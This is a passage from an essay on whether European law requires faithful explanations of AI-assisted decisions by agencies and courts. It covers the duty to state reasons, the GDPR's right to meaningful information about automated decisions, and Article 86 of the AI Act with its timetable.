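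Someone also has to write the fixed rules. If a statute lets officials excuse a short delay for a good reason, nobody can list every good reason in advance. The agency could leave those cases to officials. If it instead used a model to weigh the considerations on the form, people could see the considerations, but it would again be unclear why some counted for more than others.

Where the law can be put into rules, this design makes endorsement much easier. An official can study the savings rule once, satisfy herself that it states the law correctly, and adopt it for every case. The software ensures that the rule determines the verdict. Her belief in the rule satisfies PJS′, and the software's consistent application of it satisfies faithfulness. Somebody still has to check the findings in individual files, but checking whether a bank balance is above $10,000 takes far less time than checking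 a whole decision.

### What European law requires of courts and agencies

Several rules of European law might require an agency or court that uses such a system to give an explanation. The oldest is the duty of courts to state reasons, which European judges derive from the right to a fair trial in Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights and Article 47 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. A court must answer any argument that could decide the case, but it need not answer every argument.

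In *Ruiz Torija v. Spain* (1994), a tenant had argued that his landlord sued too late, and a Spanish appeal court ruled against him without mentioning the argument. The European Court of Human Rights found a violation because it could not tell whether the Spanish court had overlooked the argument or rejected it, and, if it had rejected it, why. A paragraph rejecting the argument, which a language model can write in seconds, would normally have been enough, even though the European Court seemed concerned with the Spanish court's actual reasons. The European minimum doesn't require the reasoning to be correct, let alone that the judge believe it.

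The purpose of the duty is more demanding than the test. In 1987 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the case of Georges Heylens, a Belgian football trainer whose diploma the French authorities had refused to recognize without explaining why. It held that he must be able to find out the reasons so that he could decide, knowing the relevant facts, whether it was worth going to court. The claimant who reads that her savings are too high will probably not appeal, since she knows what is in her account. She decides without knowing the most important fact, even though the letter was clear and stated the law correctly.

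The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, comes closer to requiring faithfulness. It gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a solely automated decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. In February 2025 the Court of Justice applied this right to an Austrian woman whom a mobile phone company had turned down after an automated credit check. It held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. Giving her only the algorithm would not be enough, because she couldn't understand it, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might help.

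On that reading, an explanation has to be faithful and intelligible, but nobody has to believe that the reason it gives is a good one. If the classifier had used the address, a letter that cited savings would fail, however clearly it was written. Admitting the use of the address might satisfy this particular right, although the refusal could still break other laws.

The word "solely" narrows the right's scope. A decision is not solely automated if an official with the authority and competence to change the result genuinely reviews the claim, but a token review doesn't count. The Court of Justice held in 2023 that a credit score can be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it, so the rule may still apply to an agency whose officials nearly always follow the classifier. It generally wouldn't apply to a judge who consults a program and then makes up her own mind.

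Article 86 of the EU's AI Act partly fills this gap because it also covers decisions that people make on the basis of an AI system's output. It applies to "high-risk" systems on a list in the Act, including those that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits and those that help judges research and interpret facts and law and apply the law to a case. The list doesn't include tools for purely administrative tasks, such as removing names from judgments. A person who believes such a decision harms her health, safety or fundamental rights can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already give her the same right, so the GDPR often takes precedence.

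It isn't clear how faithful these explanations must be. An agency would misstate its classifier's role if it said the classifier had merely assisted when it had in effect decided the claim. But "the main elements of the decision" could mean either the factors that produced the refusal or the legal grounds the agency relies on. If it means the legal grounds, the savings letter might be enough, as long as the agency also disclosed what the classifier did. Reading it as the factors that produced the refusal fits the purpose of the right better, because a person can't usefully challenge an AI system's influence if the explanation leaves out what influenced the result.

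The timetable adds to the uncertainty. Article 86 has applied since August 2, 2026, the AI Act's general starting date. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, did not change Article 86, but it postponed to December 2, 2027 the rules that classify the listed systems as high-risk. Because Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, a claimant may find it hard to rely on before then. The Act generally applies to a system already in use on that date only if the system's design later changes significantly, but public authorities must make their systems comply by August 2, 2030 regardless. A claimant who faces an agency's existing classifier may therefore have to wait until 2030.

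Other disclosure rules in the Act are already in force and apply whether or not a system is high-risk, according to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), a law firm's guide for technology companies. One requires organizations to disclose that AI generated a text if they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest. This rule might cover a published judgment, though probably not a private letter about benefits. It exempts text that a person has reviewed and for which someone holds editorial responsibility. A judge who reads and signs an AI-drafted opinion would probably be exempt, whether or not she believes the opinion's reasons.
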